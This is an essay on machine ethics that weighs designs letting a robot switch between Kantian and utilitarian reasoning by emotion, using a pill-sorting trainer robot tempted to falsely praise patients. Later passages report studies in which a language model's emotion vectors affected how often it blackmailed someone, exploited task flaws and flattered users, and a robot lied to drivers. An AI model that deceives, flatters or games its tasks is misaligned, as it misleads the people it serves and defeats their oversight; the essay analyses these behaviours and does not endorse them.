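The emotional versions make a model behave like a robot that lies because a learner is upset. This doesn't contradict the finding that compassionate people are less willing to push the man off the footbridge, because the emotional versions vividly described the people who would benefit from breaking the rule. Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context by adjusting its internal activity. A designer could use this to make the pill-sorting robot less responsive to distress, although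 no one has tried it on such a robot.

A change of theory may make little difference to what a model recommends. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models to judge 100 scenarios and name the moral theory behind each judgement, with step-by-step reasoning on or off. Turning it on changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the named theory in 9% to 19%. Some of this was noise, since the named theory varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios even when Madur asked the same question three times without changing anything. A robot that named a different theory on two occasions might therefore have reached the same decision in the same way both times.

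Small changes in a question's wording can also make a model seem to have switched ethical theories. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that one of OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than the older GPT-4o. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four models and several wordings. GPT-4o answered yes to "Should I pull the lever?" only 14% of the time, mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. Nine days earlier, it had answered yes to the same question 30% of the time. When the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time.

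In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o never recommended pushing under any wording. The reasoning model o3-mini recommended it 2% of the time when the question only named the dilemma, but 71% of the time when the question described the scene. A designer who tested a robot with only one wording could easily mistake a refusal for a Kantian principle.

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) contains the example most like false praise. A dying woman with dementia asks each morning where her husband is, and her child says that he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. Nokhiz and colleagues asked three small models about this lie, using three wordings that emphasized duty. They then translated the answers into logical statements and looked for conflicts between them. Seven of nine pairs conflicted, but only one of nine did when the questions emphasized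 outcomes.

The 78% probably overstates the problem. In one of these pairs, a model's first answer made the rightness of the lie depend on motives and consequences, and its second made it depend on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency, but a person could accept both statements. The rewording also changed the content of the questions. One question mentioned a duty to tell the truth and the other a duty to protect a vulnerable person, so answers that gave weight to duties could reasonably differ. Even so, a designer should try many wordings of the same lesson before letting a language model decide whether to lie in it.

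### Training with both kinds of reward

Designers can also train moral theories into a language model. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi did this in 2024 by rewarding a model's choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Their utilitarian reward was the players' combined payoff. Their deontological reward penalized the model for cheating a partner who had just cooperated. Training shifted the model's behaviour in the intended direction, and some of the change carried over to other games.

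*MoralReason* (2025) questions how far this result generalizes, because the training was long and the test games were similar to the training game. It also objects that the training rewards only the model's final choices, not its reasoning, which makes it harder to see why the model chose as it did.

The game is also a limited guide to the pill-sorting robot because its two moral rewards never conflict. With typical payoffs, two cooperating players get 3 points each, a cheat gets 4 while the victim gets 0, and two cheats get 1 each. The combined payoffs are 6, 4 and 2, so cooperating always raises the total, whatever the partner does. Cooperating also never breaks the rule against cheating a cooperative partner. A model that always cooperates therefore earns the most from either reward, so an arbiter would have no conflict to settle.

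A harder test would reward a model for keeping the learner in practice and penalize it for lying to her. With the utilitarian scores from the vitamin example, false praise would score 5 minus the penalty and the truth would score 2, so the trained robot would lie if the penalty was below 3 and be honest if it was above 3. The designer would therefore settle the conflict before the first lesson by choosing the size of the penalty.

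## Whether one agent can coherently alternate between the theories

A designer can write an emotional switch in a few lines of code, but a robot that follows Kant when calm and utilitarianism when upset may not really be following either theory. There are also reasons to doubt that the switching rule can be neutral, that the robot's choices will be consistent over time, and that anyone could tell whether it had resolved a conflict correctly. Each objection has a reasonable reply, but several of the replies support a different design.

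### Duty that depends on a feeling

*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) describes the categorical imperative as a principle that "unconditionally binds all rational beings". This is a problem for a robot that sometimes sets the principle aside:

1. A requirement binds unconditionally only if it applies whatever the agent wants or feels.
2. The robot applies Kant's requirement only when its empathy is below some level, such as 0.3.
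3. The robot therefore treats the requirement as conditional on a feeling.
4. An agent that does this isn't following Kant, even on the days when it tells the truth.

Kant observed in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that people who break a duty still want the rule to hold generally. They make an exception for themselves, just this once, to suit an inclination (a desire or feeling that draws them towards an act). A robot that switches theories through emotion makes such exceptions routinely. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020), which models several theories for machines, allows no modification of its Kantian principles because Kant so firmly opposed exceptions.

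Kant did value sympathy. White notes in *Autonomous Reboot* that he advised people to seek out the poor, the suffering and the imprisoned in order to feel for them. The advice comes from *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant holds that people should cultivate sympathetic feeling because it helps them do what the thought of duty alone might not. Sympathy could help a trainer notice that the learner is close to tears and look for a gentle way to tell her the truth, but it couldn't give the trainer permission to lie. In an essay published the same year, Kant denied that anyone has a right to lie out of love for humanity, even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Many of his followers think he went too far about the murderer, but the essay leaves little doubt that he would have rejected false praise.

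An example from the philosopher Barbara Herman helps explain why Kant gave sympathy only a supporting role. A kind passer-by sees a man struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and feels like helping. The man may be stealing a painting, but the feeling alone would not lead the passer-by to check. Likewise, the robot can't tell from the learner's frustrated face whether the misplaced pill is dangerous.

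The designers can reply that the robot only needs to act acceptably, not to be a Kantian. White discusses T. M. Powers's similar idea that a right act counts the same whether a person or a machine performs it. Kant's own example of a shopkeeper who is honest only because it is good for business supports this reply up to a point. His customers get the right change, so they have no cause to complain about his motives. But if he cheats them whenever honesty would be unprofitable, they can complain about their change. The learner would likewise be complaining about her pills rather than about whether the robot was a sincere Kantian.

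A designer could also make some duties unconditional and leave the rest open. According to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2020), John-Stewart Gordon suggests giving robots a binding list of acts to avoid, based on what different moral theories agree is wrong, and letting them balance the theories within those limits. The list would surely forbid concealing that a heart drug had been misplaced. It wouldn't settle what to say about a misplaced vitamin, because Kantians and utilitarians can disagree about that, and the switch is meant to handle such disagreements.

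### Tonkens's challenge

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a stranger problem, which is that building a Kantian machine may itself violate Kantian ethics. White presents the argument as a dilemma:

- **The machine is not free.** A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, and so able to act wrongly. Machine ethicists want a robot that reliably acts well because its programming leaves it no alternative. Such a robot isn't a Kantian agent.
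- **The machine is free.** It would then have dignity, and people would have to treat it as an end in itself. Tonkens argues that its makers would be treating it merely as a means, which breaks the principle they want it to follow. They would also owe it rights and a status like those of a person, which he assumes they don't want to grant.

*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* reaches a related conclusion from the premise that the moral law can be an "ought" only for an agent that could break it. A genuinely moral robot would therefore have to be capable of immorality. The paper argues that we cannot morally want such robots, only ones that simulate moral behaviour.

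White disagrees with Tonkens about free machines. He argues that creating them would not violate the categorical imperative, that engineers are even required to create them, and that people would have to grant rights to certain kinds of machine. He compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for how they bring up their children. The comparison also suggests an answer to the charge that engineers would be using the machine merely as a means. A couple may have a child partly because they want someone to take over the farm, and this wrongs the child only if that is all they care about.

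The pill-sorting robot isn't free, so nobody wrongs it by making it teach. An emotional switch wouldn't make it free. Kant called a will "heteronomous" if something other than its own reason determines it, and an empathy score is no more the robot's own reason than a fixed rule is. White similarly argues that an agent controlled by something like the governor in Arkin's armed robot is not autonomous, and so is not a moral agent in Kant's sense.

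The Kantian duty therefore falls on the designer, who *is* rational and free. She decides in advance to release a robot that will lie to upset learners. She can't say that sympathy overcame her, because she hasn't met them. Her maxim is roughly "I will have robots tell upset learners that wrong boxes are right, so that they keep practising." If every manufacturer acted on it, upset learners would stop believing robots, so the maxim would defeat itself, as a human trainer's would.

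### The rule that picks the theory

*Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next* expresses the hope of sidestepping the dispute over which moral theory is correct. The switching rule may just move the dispute:

1. When the theories agree, the switch makes no difference.
2. When they disagree, the switch determines what the robot does.
3. A rule that settles every disagreement between moral theories does the work of a moral theory.
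4. Kantian ethics doesn't support the rule, and utilitarianism supports it only if it happens to have the best results, so the designer has to defend it on other grounds.

In the case of the misplaced vitamin, the robot's policy amounts to "lie to upset learners about minor mistakes, but tell calm ones the truth". That sentence doesn't mention Kant or utilitarianism, and people can debate it like any other moral principle.

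Emotional switching also adds to the choices that designers must already defend. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, describes four steps from a theory to a working machine. The designers choose an interpretation of the theory, decide how it should guide choices, turn that into an algorithm and fit the machine to its surroundings. Even if a whole community agreed on the first two steps, the engineers could build a robot that failed to reflect the community's morality. An ethicist may not understand the algorithm, and an engineer may not understand the theory. Stenseke also warns that small technical details can affect a machine's behaviour as much as its main principles do. Raising the empathy threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 might affect the learner more than choosing between two interpretations of Kant.

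Ross and other pluralists would reject the demand for a master rule. Ross thought that our judgement, though fallible, is the only guide to which duty is weightier. Particularists go further and hold, as Stenseke explains, that a moral reason can matter in one case and not in another. If people can act well without a master rule, perhaps a robot can too.

But an emotion formula is itself a crude rule. Suppose the learner looks frustrated and ready to give up because her daughter has just phoned to cancel a visit. A human trainer who heard the call would realize that praising the pill box won't help. The robot gets the same ratings as it would if the pills had upset her, so it computes the same level of empathy and tells the same lie. The designer could add a component for bad news, but that wouldn't help if the next learner were upset because the room is too hot.

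Olson criticizes approaches that assume people can list their moral intuitions in advance, because new situations often need further judgement to resolve conflicts and exceptions. The components and weights of the empathy formula are such a list. Software trained on thousands of lessons might respond sensibly to the phone call, and its response might even count as judgement. But it would be processing the whole situation, so there would be little reason to reduce that situation to a level of empathy first.

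Ross also thinks that an outweighed duty still counts. If you break a promise in order to help someone in distress, he thinks you should feel some compunction and make it up to the person you let down. By the same reasoning, a trainer who gave false praise might owe the learner the truth later. By contrast, when a robot switches to utilitarianism, the Kantian objection no longer applies, and the robot has no reason to make amends unless doing so has good results.

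The pluralist reply therefore supports building a robot that weighs duties rather than one that switches theories. Designers who trust Ross's kind of judgement could use his theory alone, since it already involves weighing honesty against kindness.

### Different theories for different jobs

Stenseke offers a more sympathetic account of using several theories, in which they are complementary rules of thumb for different situations. He illustrates it with a story about three robots:

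- KantBot immediately jumps into a river to save a child, but ruins surprise parties because it refuses to lie.
- Benthamizer works out a fair way to share a town's resources, but is still calculating when a fire breaks out.
- AristoMatic, which learns virtues from examples, strengthens the community but mistakes the recklessness of thrill-seekers for courage.

The townspeople come to see the value of combining the robots' strengths. A doctor also combines two methods when she uses a checklist in an emergency and a detailed calculation in the clinic. Switching between them is coherent because both serve the patient's health. To defend a robot's switching in the same way, its designer has to name a purpose that Kantian and utilitarian reasoning both serve.

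Stenseke discusses one possible answer, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of three theories condemn the same acts. The theories are Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism (which favours the rules with the best results) and contractualism (which favours principles that nobody could reasonably reject). Their supporters, he wrote, are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

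If Parfit is right, a conflict between the robot's verdicts means it has used an inferior version of a theory or applied one badly. The arbiter should then favour whichever procedure is more reliable in the circumstances. Its choice could reasonably depend on how much time is left or how well the robot can predict results, but the learner's tears are poor evidence about either. If Parfit is wrong, the theories may have different aims, and the comparison with the doctor's two methods fails.

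Stenseke also doubts that machines should be based on moral theories at all. *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023) argues that machines lack the resources that would justify using such theories, and will for the foreseeable future. His later thesis lists moral imagination, human-level autonomy and the ability to consider different kinds of moral reason among these resources. KantBot has only the principle, whereas most people who read Kant already understand why a surprise party is harmless, whatever they make of his views on lying. Stenseke recommends starting from how norms work in a particular human practice, which here would mean watching how good therapists correct their patients.

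His claim about what machines lack is less certain for language models, which can now generate several kinds of moral reasons about a single case. It still applies to the 2022 design, in which the robot has information only about whether the learner did well and whether she is frustrated.

### Two lessons that end badly

Alternation also means that a robot can treat like cases differently. Arkin and colleagues want the arbiter to allow for moods that change from day to day, as a parent's do. Parents often regret the inconsistency that results. Suppose two learners make the same mistake about a vitamin, and the robot falsely praises one and corrects the other. If the corrected learner asks why, the robot could cite a fact about the first learner, such as that she was in tears. A high empathy level left over from the robot's previous lesson would not justify the difference.

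A robot that changes theories can also defeat its own plans. Suppose the learner misplaces a vitamin on Monday and is upset. The robot follows utilitarianism and tells her that the box is right, a plan that works only if she doesn't find out. On Tuesday she is calm and asks whether Monday's box was really right. The robot now follows Kant, so it refuses to tell a second lie and admits the first. She is humiliated and gives up the lessons. With invented utilitarian scores, the possible courses are:

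| Course of action | Utilitarian score | Lies told |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth on both days | +2 | 0 |
| Lie on Monday and again on Tuesday | +5 | 2 |
| Lie on Monday and admit it on Tuesday | −4 | 1 |

A consistent Kantian would take the first course and a consistent utilitarian the second. The switching robot takes the third, which has worse results than the first and includes a lie that the first avoids. Kant didn't rank actions by counting lies, but no Kantian would prefer the third course to the first. Each day the robot followed the theory it was using at the time, but its overall course is wrong under both theories.

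One remedy is for the robot to predict its own switching. If *p* is the probability that the learner will be calm when she asks, the expected score for lying on Monday is:

5(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 5 − 9*p*

Lying scores higher than the 2 points for honesty only if *p* is below one third. If she is calm four-fifths of the time, lying scores −2.2 because the robot would probably confess on Tuesday, so even the utilitarian procedure recommends telling the truth on Monday. The 2022 design couldn't make this calculation, since it looks up one situation at a time.

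The robot could also choose a whole policy at the start. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, an article about decisions under moral uncertainty, allows the options to be plans as well as single acts. A robot that compared the three plans in the table would immediately reject the plan to lie and then confess, choose one of the other two, and keep to it whatever the learner's mood on Tuesday.

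In an online discussion of a related puzzle, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to a similar solution. He argues that an agent at its second choice has no reason to rule out an option merely because it could have had something better earlier. The robot has already lied on Monday, so on Tuesday it can only lie again or confess. Confessing has worse results than lying again but avoids a second lie, so the two theories don't both rank it lower. The robot therefore has no reason to refuse to confess, apart from its earlier plan.

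This is a serious objection to the policy as an account of rational choice, but less of a problem for an engineer, because the software can make the robot keep to a plan even without a new reason to do so. The choice of plan matters more. A commitment to the second lie could be dangerous if the learner is asking because she wants to give the vitamins to her husband, whose doctor has told him to avoid them. A commitment to honesty carries less risk of this kind, because if the robot tells the truth on Monday, it has no lie to protect on Tuesday.

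### Scores without a common scale

Suppose the learner's daughter complains that the robot should have valued honesty over another week of practice. To show that the robot weighed the two correctly, the designers would have to compare the benefit of the practice with the wrongness of the lie. But these may have no common scale, which is also a problem for methods that add up scores from different theories.

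Plain switching avoids the problem because it never compares one theory's scores with the other's. If the designer changed the Kantian penalty for a lie from 10 to 10,000, a robot that switched theories by emotion would still make the same choices. A robot that always followed the most credible theory would also have this advantage.

The disadvantage is that the switch doesn't account for cases where much more is at stake under one theory than the other. Suppose the learner is in tears, and the robot could cheer her up slightly by revealing that a patient she knows made far worse mistakes. The utilitarian procedure scores this at 5.1 and a kind remark that reveals nothing at 5. Because her tears have switched the robot to utilitarianism, it breaks the other patient's confidence for a gain of 0.1. Most people could see that this is wrong without knowing exactly how to weigh comfort against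 privacy. Rough comparisons like this are sometimes possible when precise ones aren't, but a plain switch can't use them.

The lack of a common scale also makes it hard to answer the project's main question, whether several frameworks are better than one. Stenseke once hoped to develop a moral benchmark, like the standard tests used to compare AI models, but came to doubt that morality can be measured like image recognition or game playing. On a benchmark based only on utilitarianism or only on Kantian ethics, a switching robot could never beat a robot that applied that theory perfectly. It could score higher only if the single-theory robot made mistakes or if the researchers used some third standard, such as agreement with survey respondents. Stenseke doesn't think such difficulties should stop the work, any more than the lack of a perfect voting system should stop people from voting.

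### What the project team concluded in 2022

In *A Metaethical Reflection*, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner asked whether it is ethical to try to create ethical robots. In favour, they argued that a robot in a nursing home needs to do more than avoid collisions, since it may have to recognize when a resident is in danger. Their reasons against were that people disagree about ethics, that programmers may not be able to reproduce moral reasoning, and that such robots might harm people and their relationships. They also noted that young children might come to imitate the robots around them.

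They conclude that there are "too many technical and non-technical concerns" to deploy a robot that tries to reason ethically like a human, and this conclusion applies to their own 2019 proposal. They don't list alternation between theories among these concerns, but they do warn that more advanced reasoning may make a robot less predictable. They also expect that developing it would take much trial and error, which would be somewhat like experimenting on people. Researchers who tested the pill-sorting robot one lesson at a time could easily miss the failure that appears only when a lie on Monday is followed by a question on Tuesday.

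The three researchers also question whether robots should reach the same moral conclusions as people. They suggest that a person may have compelling reasons to put family first, but that it is unclear whether a robot should do the same. This weakens one of the original arguments for emotional switching, that it resembles human reasoning, because even if people do alternate between moral theories as their feelings change, a robot might do better not to.

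The researchers consider it more defensible to program robots to follow formal laws or codes, such as clinical manuals. A code for this robot could require it to point out every misplaced medicine. People would still disagree about how to interpret the code, but they could read it and object before the robot taught anyone. The researchers also want people with disabilities and other underrepresented groups to help decide how social robots are designed and used. For the pill-sorting lesson, that would include patients with Parkinson's disease who have struggled with an organizer.

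## Whether simulated guilt or empathy is enough

A human trainer might lie to a learner that the learner's pills are in order, and the learner might then take the wrong heart drug and spend a night in hospital. If the trainer is a decent person, she will keep remembering the lie with guilt, be reluctant to lie again and want to make amends. Her guilt will probably also show in her face, so the learner's family can see that she takes the harm seriously. A robot in her place would have a number that its software raised after the accident.

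The objection that a machine has no emotions to consult mixes up three questions:

- Is the robot a moral agent, meaning that it can act for moral reasons and deserve blame?
- Does it behave better with a guilt or empathy level than without one?
- Do its displays of emotion mislead the people around it?

Simulated guilt can be enough for one purpose but not another. A robot could lie less often because of its guilt level without being a moral agent. Its apologies could still mislead the learner, even if the guilt level worked well.

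### What a guilt level can do

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay about military robots, treats human guilt partly as a way of correcting errors. When other people criticize us, guilt leads us to revise how we see the situations in which we chose badly. On this account, a robot could have "machine guilt" without any pain if it had:

- a record that it did the wrong thing
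- a measure of how serious the wrong was
- a mechanism that uses both to change how it rates its possible actions.

The armed robot's ethical adaptor lacked the last of these, because its guilt level switched off weapons without correcting the faulty damage estimates.

The hard part for the pill-sorting robot is deciding which action to rate lower. After the accident, it could become warier of giving any praise, of praising badly sorted boxes, or only of praising boxes that contain heart drugs. If it became warier of giving any praise, the learner would no longer be told when she had done well. A guilt level alone doesn't identify the act, so the software also has to store a description of the act, and the designer has to choose how general that description should be.

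| What guilt does | In a human trainer | In a robot with a guilt level |
|---|---|---|
| Draws attention to a wrong | She keeps thinking about the lie | The level rises once a sensor or a person reports harm |
| Discourages a repeat | She dreads doing it again | The software can rate similar acts lower |
| Prompts amends | She confesses and checks the next box herself | The robot can carry out repairs that its designer has programmed |
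| Shows others that she cares | Her distress is visible and hard to fake | A sad gesture is as easy to produce as a happy one |

The robot's numerical guilt level is best at discouraging it from repeating a wrong. It is less good at drawing attention to a wrong, because people can feel guilty before they know of any harm. The trainer might worry overnight that the white tablet was the heart drug and phone the learner early the next morning, but a robot whose guilt rises only after someone reports harm would not make that call.

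### What feeling would add to empathy

Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Artificial companions*, distinguishes empathy as cognition from empathy as feeling. Psychologists similarly separate cognitive empathy (representing another person's state of mind) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling). A robot that rates the learner's frustration at 0.8 has at most a simple form of cognitive empathy.

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot needs more than simulated guilt or empathy. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that people use their own capacity for pleasure and pain as an "internal moral lab". When we imagine badly hurting someone, we flinch, and this moves us not to do it. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathize with a woman in labour, but Véliz thinks they must know what some pain is like.

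In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that a machine could know everything about pain except how it feels. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Humans already rely on such knowledge when they conclude that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, since nobody knows what being an octopus is like. The example isn't decisive, because the people who reach that conclusion have all felt pain themselves. Semler concedes that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative.

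Cognitive empathy doesn't ensure kindness. A con artist may know which compliment will make an old woman trust him. People often feel concern through affective empathy, because sharing another person's distress is unpleasant. A robot's designer has to supply that concern by choosing a goal, such as the learner's health. If the goal is instead the number of lessons she completes, the robot will use its reading of her mood to keep her taking lessons.

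### Would a robot without feelings be a psychopath?

In another article from 2010, Coeckelbergh argued that a robot which only followed rules would resemble a psychopath:

1. Full moral agency depends on emotions.
2. Current robots have no consciousness, mental states or feelings, so they have no emotions.
3. The most they can do is follow rules.
4. An agent that follows rules without moral emotions is like a psychopath, and therefore dangerous.

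However, he suggested that future robots might learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral, and that this might be enough, because people also rely on appearances when they judge each other. The learner, for example, can't inspect her human trainer's feelings.

Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence alone doesn't produce moral agency. Some have above-average IQs and can report what other people consider wrong, but they feel no guilt and have no moral convictions of their own. She cites Neil Levy's view that psychopaths are not full moral agents.

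Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly anyway, or they may fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves rationally, not because they lack feelings. Jeanette Kennett argued from the case of autism that moral agency doesn't require empathy, since autistic people lack empathy but can make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola replied that autistic people tend to lack only cognitive empathy, while psychopaths lack affective empathy, which she thinks is the kind that matters for moral agency. These are rough generalizations about varied groups of people, and they can't show whether a machine with no feelings at all could be a moral agent.

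The comparison with psychopaths is also misleading about the source of the danger. A psychopath is dangerous because he wants things such as money or excitement, and neither guilt nor sympathy holds him back. The pill-sorting robot has no such desires, but it is dangerous if its designer gave it a poor goal or rule. Empathy may not correct that, since in this lesson empathy is the reason for the lie. A robot that always reported misplaced medicine would seem cold, but the learner would be safer with it. Giving a robot the appearance of emotion doesn't make it less like a psychopath either, because a skilled psychopath can fake remorse.

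### Acting for the right reasons

Véliz uses the term "moral zombie" for a being that acts like a moral agent but feels nothing, and she thinks algorithms are partly like this. If a robot carries a woman's shopping because she is struggling, her struggle is an instruction to the robot and not a reason, since the robot doesn't care about her aching arms. Véliz writes that for a machine without feelings, values can only be items on a list, perhaps ranked by numerical weight, and this description fits the empathy formula well.

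Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2015. They described two soldiers who obey every law of war, one of whom fights because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, while the other is a sociopath. Both seem morally troubling even if they never shoot the wrong person. They concluded that acting well requires acting for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot do this, however accurate it is. They accepted that other considerations can outweigh this objection, for instance if the weapons make far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

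*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, so a machine that can't act for a wrong reason may be preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. Similarly, a tired human trainer might tell the learner that her box is fine just to get home, a motive the robot doesn't have. But the robot's manufacturer might have a reason to make it give the same false reassurance, if happy customers renew their contracts.

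Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to building ethics into machines because he thinks the project rests on a flawed understanding of ethics. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he treats ethics as far more personal than engineers usually assume. The trainer whose lie put the learner in hospital has to live with having done it, and if she later warns a colleague against kind lies, the warning carries weight because of what she did. A robot could repeat her words, but they would not carry the same weight, because it has no life in which the accident could matter.

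Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so a state that plays the role of guilt would count as guilt or as near enough. Semler applies similar reasoning to moral agency and argues that four capacities are central to it, none of which requires consciousness:

- **Intentional action** requires beliefs, desires and intentions, which people often have without feeling anything. Someone can want a pen to write with and have no sensation of wanting it.
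- **Moral concepts** such as pain and wrongness must be available for use in varied situations.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons** means noticing what matters morally, counting it for or against an action, and acting differently when the reasons change.
- **Moral understanding** includes being able to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

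The robot in the 2022 design fails this test too, because it couldn't explain why hiding a misplaced heart drug is wrong or apply the reason to a new case. So Semler and Véliz should agree that it is not a moral agent, and their dispute concerns more capable machines. A language model can at least produce good explanations and apply them to new cases, which makes its status harder to judge on Semler's view. But Semler requires more than correct use of moral words and doesn't claim that any existing system is a moral agent.

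Véliz's practical worry applies whoever is right about future machines. If people treat the robot as the guilty party, they may let off those who designed, sold and supervised it. Punishing the robot would be pointless because confinement deprives it of nothing it values, so the learner's family should complain to the manufacturer.

### Proxies for suffering

A number can improve behaviour only if it tracks something that matters. In Véliz's example, a programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid causing suffering tells it not to make people frown or cry. The algorithm would then avoid vaccinating a child who needs it, because the injection might make the child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the next unforeseen case will cause the same problem.

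The pill-sorting lesson is one of those cases. If the robot computed its empathy level from the learner's frowns, it would treat telling the learner the truth about a misplaced heart drug as the harmful option.

This objection doesn't depend on whether the robot is sentient. A human trainer who can't bear to see anyone cry makes the same mistake, even though her empathy is real. In principle, a robot without feelings could avoid it by estimating the learner's mood today and health next week.

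### Starting from the robot's own body

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues propose letting a robot's values grow out of its own needs. The robot would have internal variables to keep within limits, and simulated hormones, so that some events would be good or bad for it. It would then learn morality by living among people, roughly as a child does. In their basic scenario, the robot watches one person hit another, who cries out. It should connect the blow with the cry, respond with something like anger or compassion, and perhaps step in.

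Their model describes an emotion with four numbers. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad. Frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief when the bad thing doesn't. The overall pleasantness of the emotion is:

Valence = hope − fear − frustration + relief

(The manuscript prints the last two signs the other way round, apparently by mistake, since its text counts relief as positive.)

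Social emotions work the same way. Shame is the expectation of social punishment, such as scorn, and pride is the expectation of praise. Suppose the robot is about to tell the learner that a wrong box is right. It expects a smile from her, which it rates at 0.4, and a scolding from the nurse, which it rates at 0.7. The valence is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the robot has a reason to hold back. If the robot expects no scolding because the nurse is away, the valence is 0.4 and it has a reason to lie.

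A person with a conscience can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will ever discover. Balkenius and colleagues want the robot to internalize other people's values, so it might still expect disapproval when the nurse is out, as a well-brought-up child does. But a learner who hears false praise smiles, and the harm comes days later, whereas someone who is hit cries out at once. A robot that learned mainly from the learner's face would therefore become proud of flattering her and ashamed of being honest.

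The design includes other abilities that could correct this, such as learning the consequences of actions and working out what other people are trying to achieve. In the pill lesson, the robot's moral learning would depend mostly on those abilities, because knowing that a flat battery is bad for it would teach it very little about overdoses. The robot's hormones are only simulated numbers, so the bodily grounding probably wouldn't satisfy Véliz either. She suspects that sentience may require a biological body, with a racing heart and real goose bumps.

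### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Nobody has yet compared a pill-sorting robot that has a guilt or empathy level with one that lacks it. The best evidence that an internal emotion signal can change a machine's behaviour comes from language models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular emotions:

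1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "guilty" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, or about 205,000 stories in all.
3. They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text. They call what was left an emotion vector.

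The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain, their activity changed as the number of milligrams rose from safe to dangerous, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Next they added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose an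 activity over one that had been rated equally about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

The vectors also influenced how often the model blackmailed someone, exploited flaws in a task to get a high score, or told users what they wanted to hear. False praise is an example of this last fault, known as sycophancy. An emotion signal can therefore affect a machine's behaviour whether or not the machine feels anything, which supports the functionalists on the question of behaviour. The signal can also make behaviour worse, so a designer who wanted a warmer robot would have to check that the added warmth didn't produce more flattery.

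The study doesn't show that the model has feelings, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so. Several of their findings make the inference from vector to feeling look weak:

- The vectors represent the *concept* of an emotion, whoever has it. A message from a user who forgot her mother's birthday activates the "guilty" vector, but the guilt is hers.
- The researchers found no lasting activity that holds the model's own emotional state. It can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, but that is different from a level of guilt that persists from one lesson to the next.
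- They expect that language models also represent hunger and tiredness, and few people would conclude that a model needs lunch.

Other work has found internal representations in language models that are closer to the components of the robot's empathy formula. In 2025 Ala Tak and colleagues studied how several models infer a person's emotions from a text. They changed the models' representations of appraisals, such as whether an event was pleasant or who was responsible for it, and the emotion in the output changed as psychologists would expect. The study concerns how models recognize emotion in others, so it is evidence about cognitive empathy and not about guilt.

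### When a robot says sorry

People readily hold robots responsible. The Gradient's essay describes a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which participants had to find seven objects and a robot called Robovie judged the result. Everyone found enough, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Many became annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65% considered the robot at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, though 71% of participants believed it was acting on its own.

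An apology from a robot can also restore trust. In 2015 Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, who co-wrote the 2019 proposal, had 319 people evacuate a virtual office with the help of a robot that had already made a mistake. An apology worked if the robot waited until it next asked to be trusted, but not if it apologized straight after the mistake. This finding is useful but slightly alarming, because an apology doesn't make a robot better at finding the way out.

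In 2023, Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Howard studied how well a robot's apologies restore trust after it lies. Participants in a driving simulation were rushing a friend to hospital when a robotic assistant falsely warned them of police ahead to make them slow down. Once the lie was exposed, the robot gave one of several responses. In some it admitted the deception, including one in which it said it was sorry "from the bottom of my heart" and one in which it explained why it had lied. No response fully restored trust, but a bare "I am sorry", with no admission of lying, restored the most. Rogers thought people probably took the false warning for a technical fault. When the robot admitted the lie, explaining why it had lied restored the most trust.

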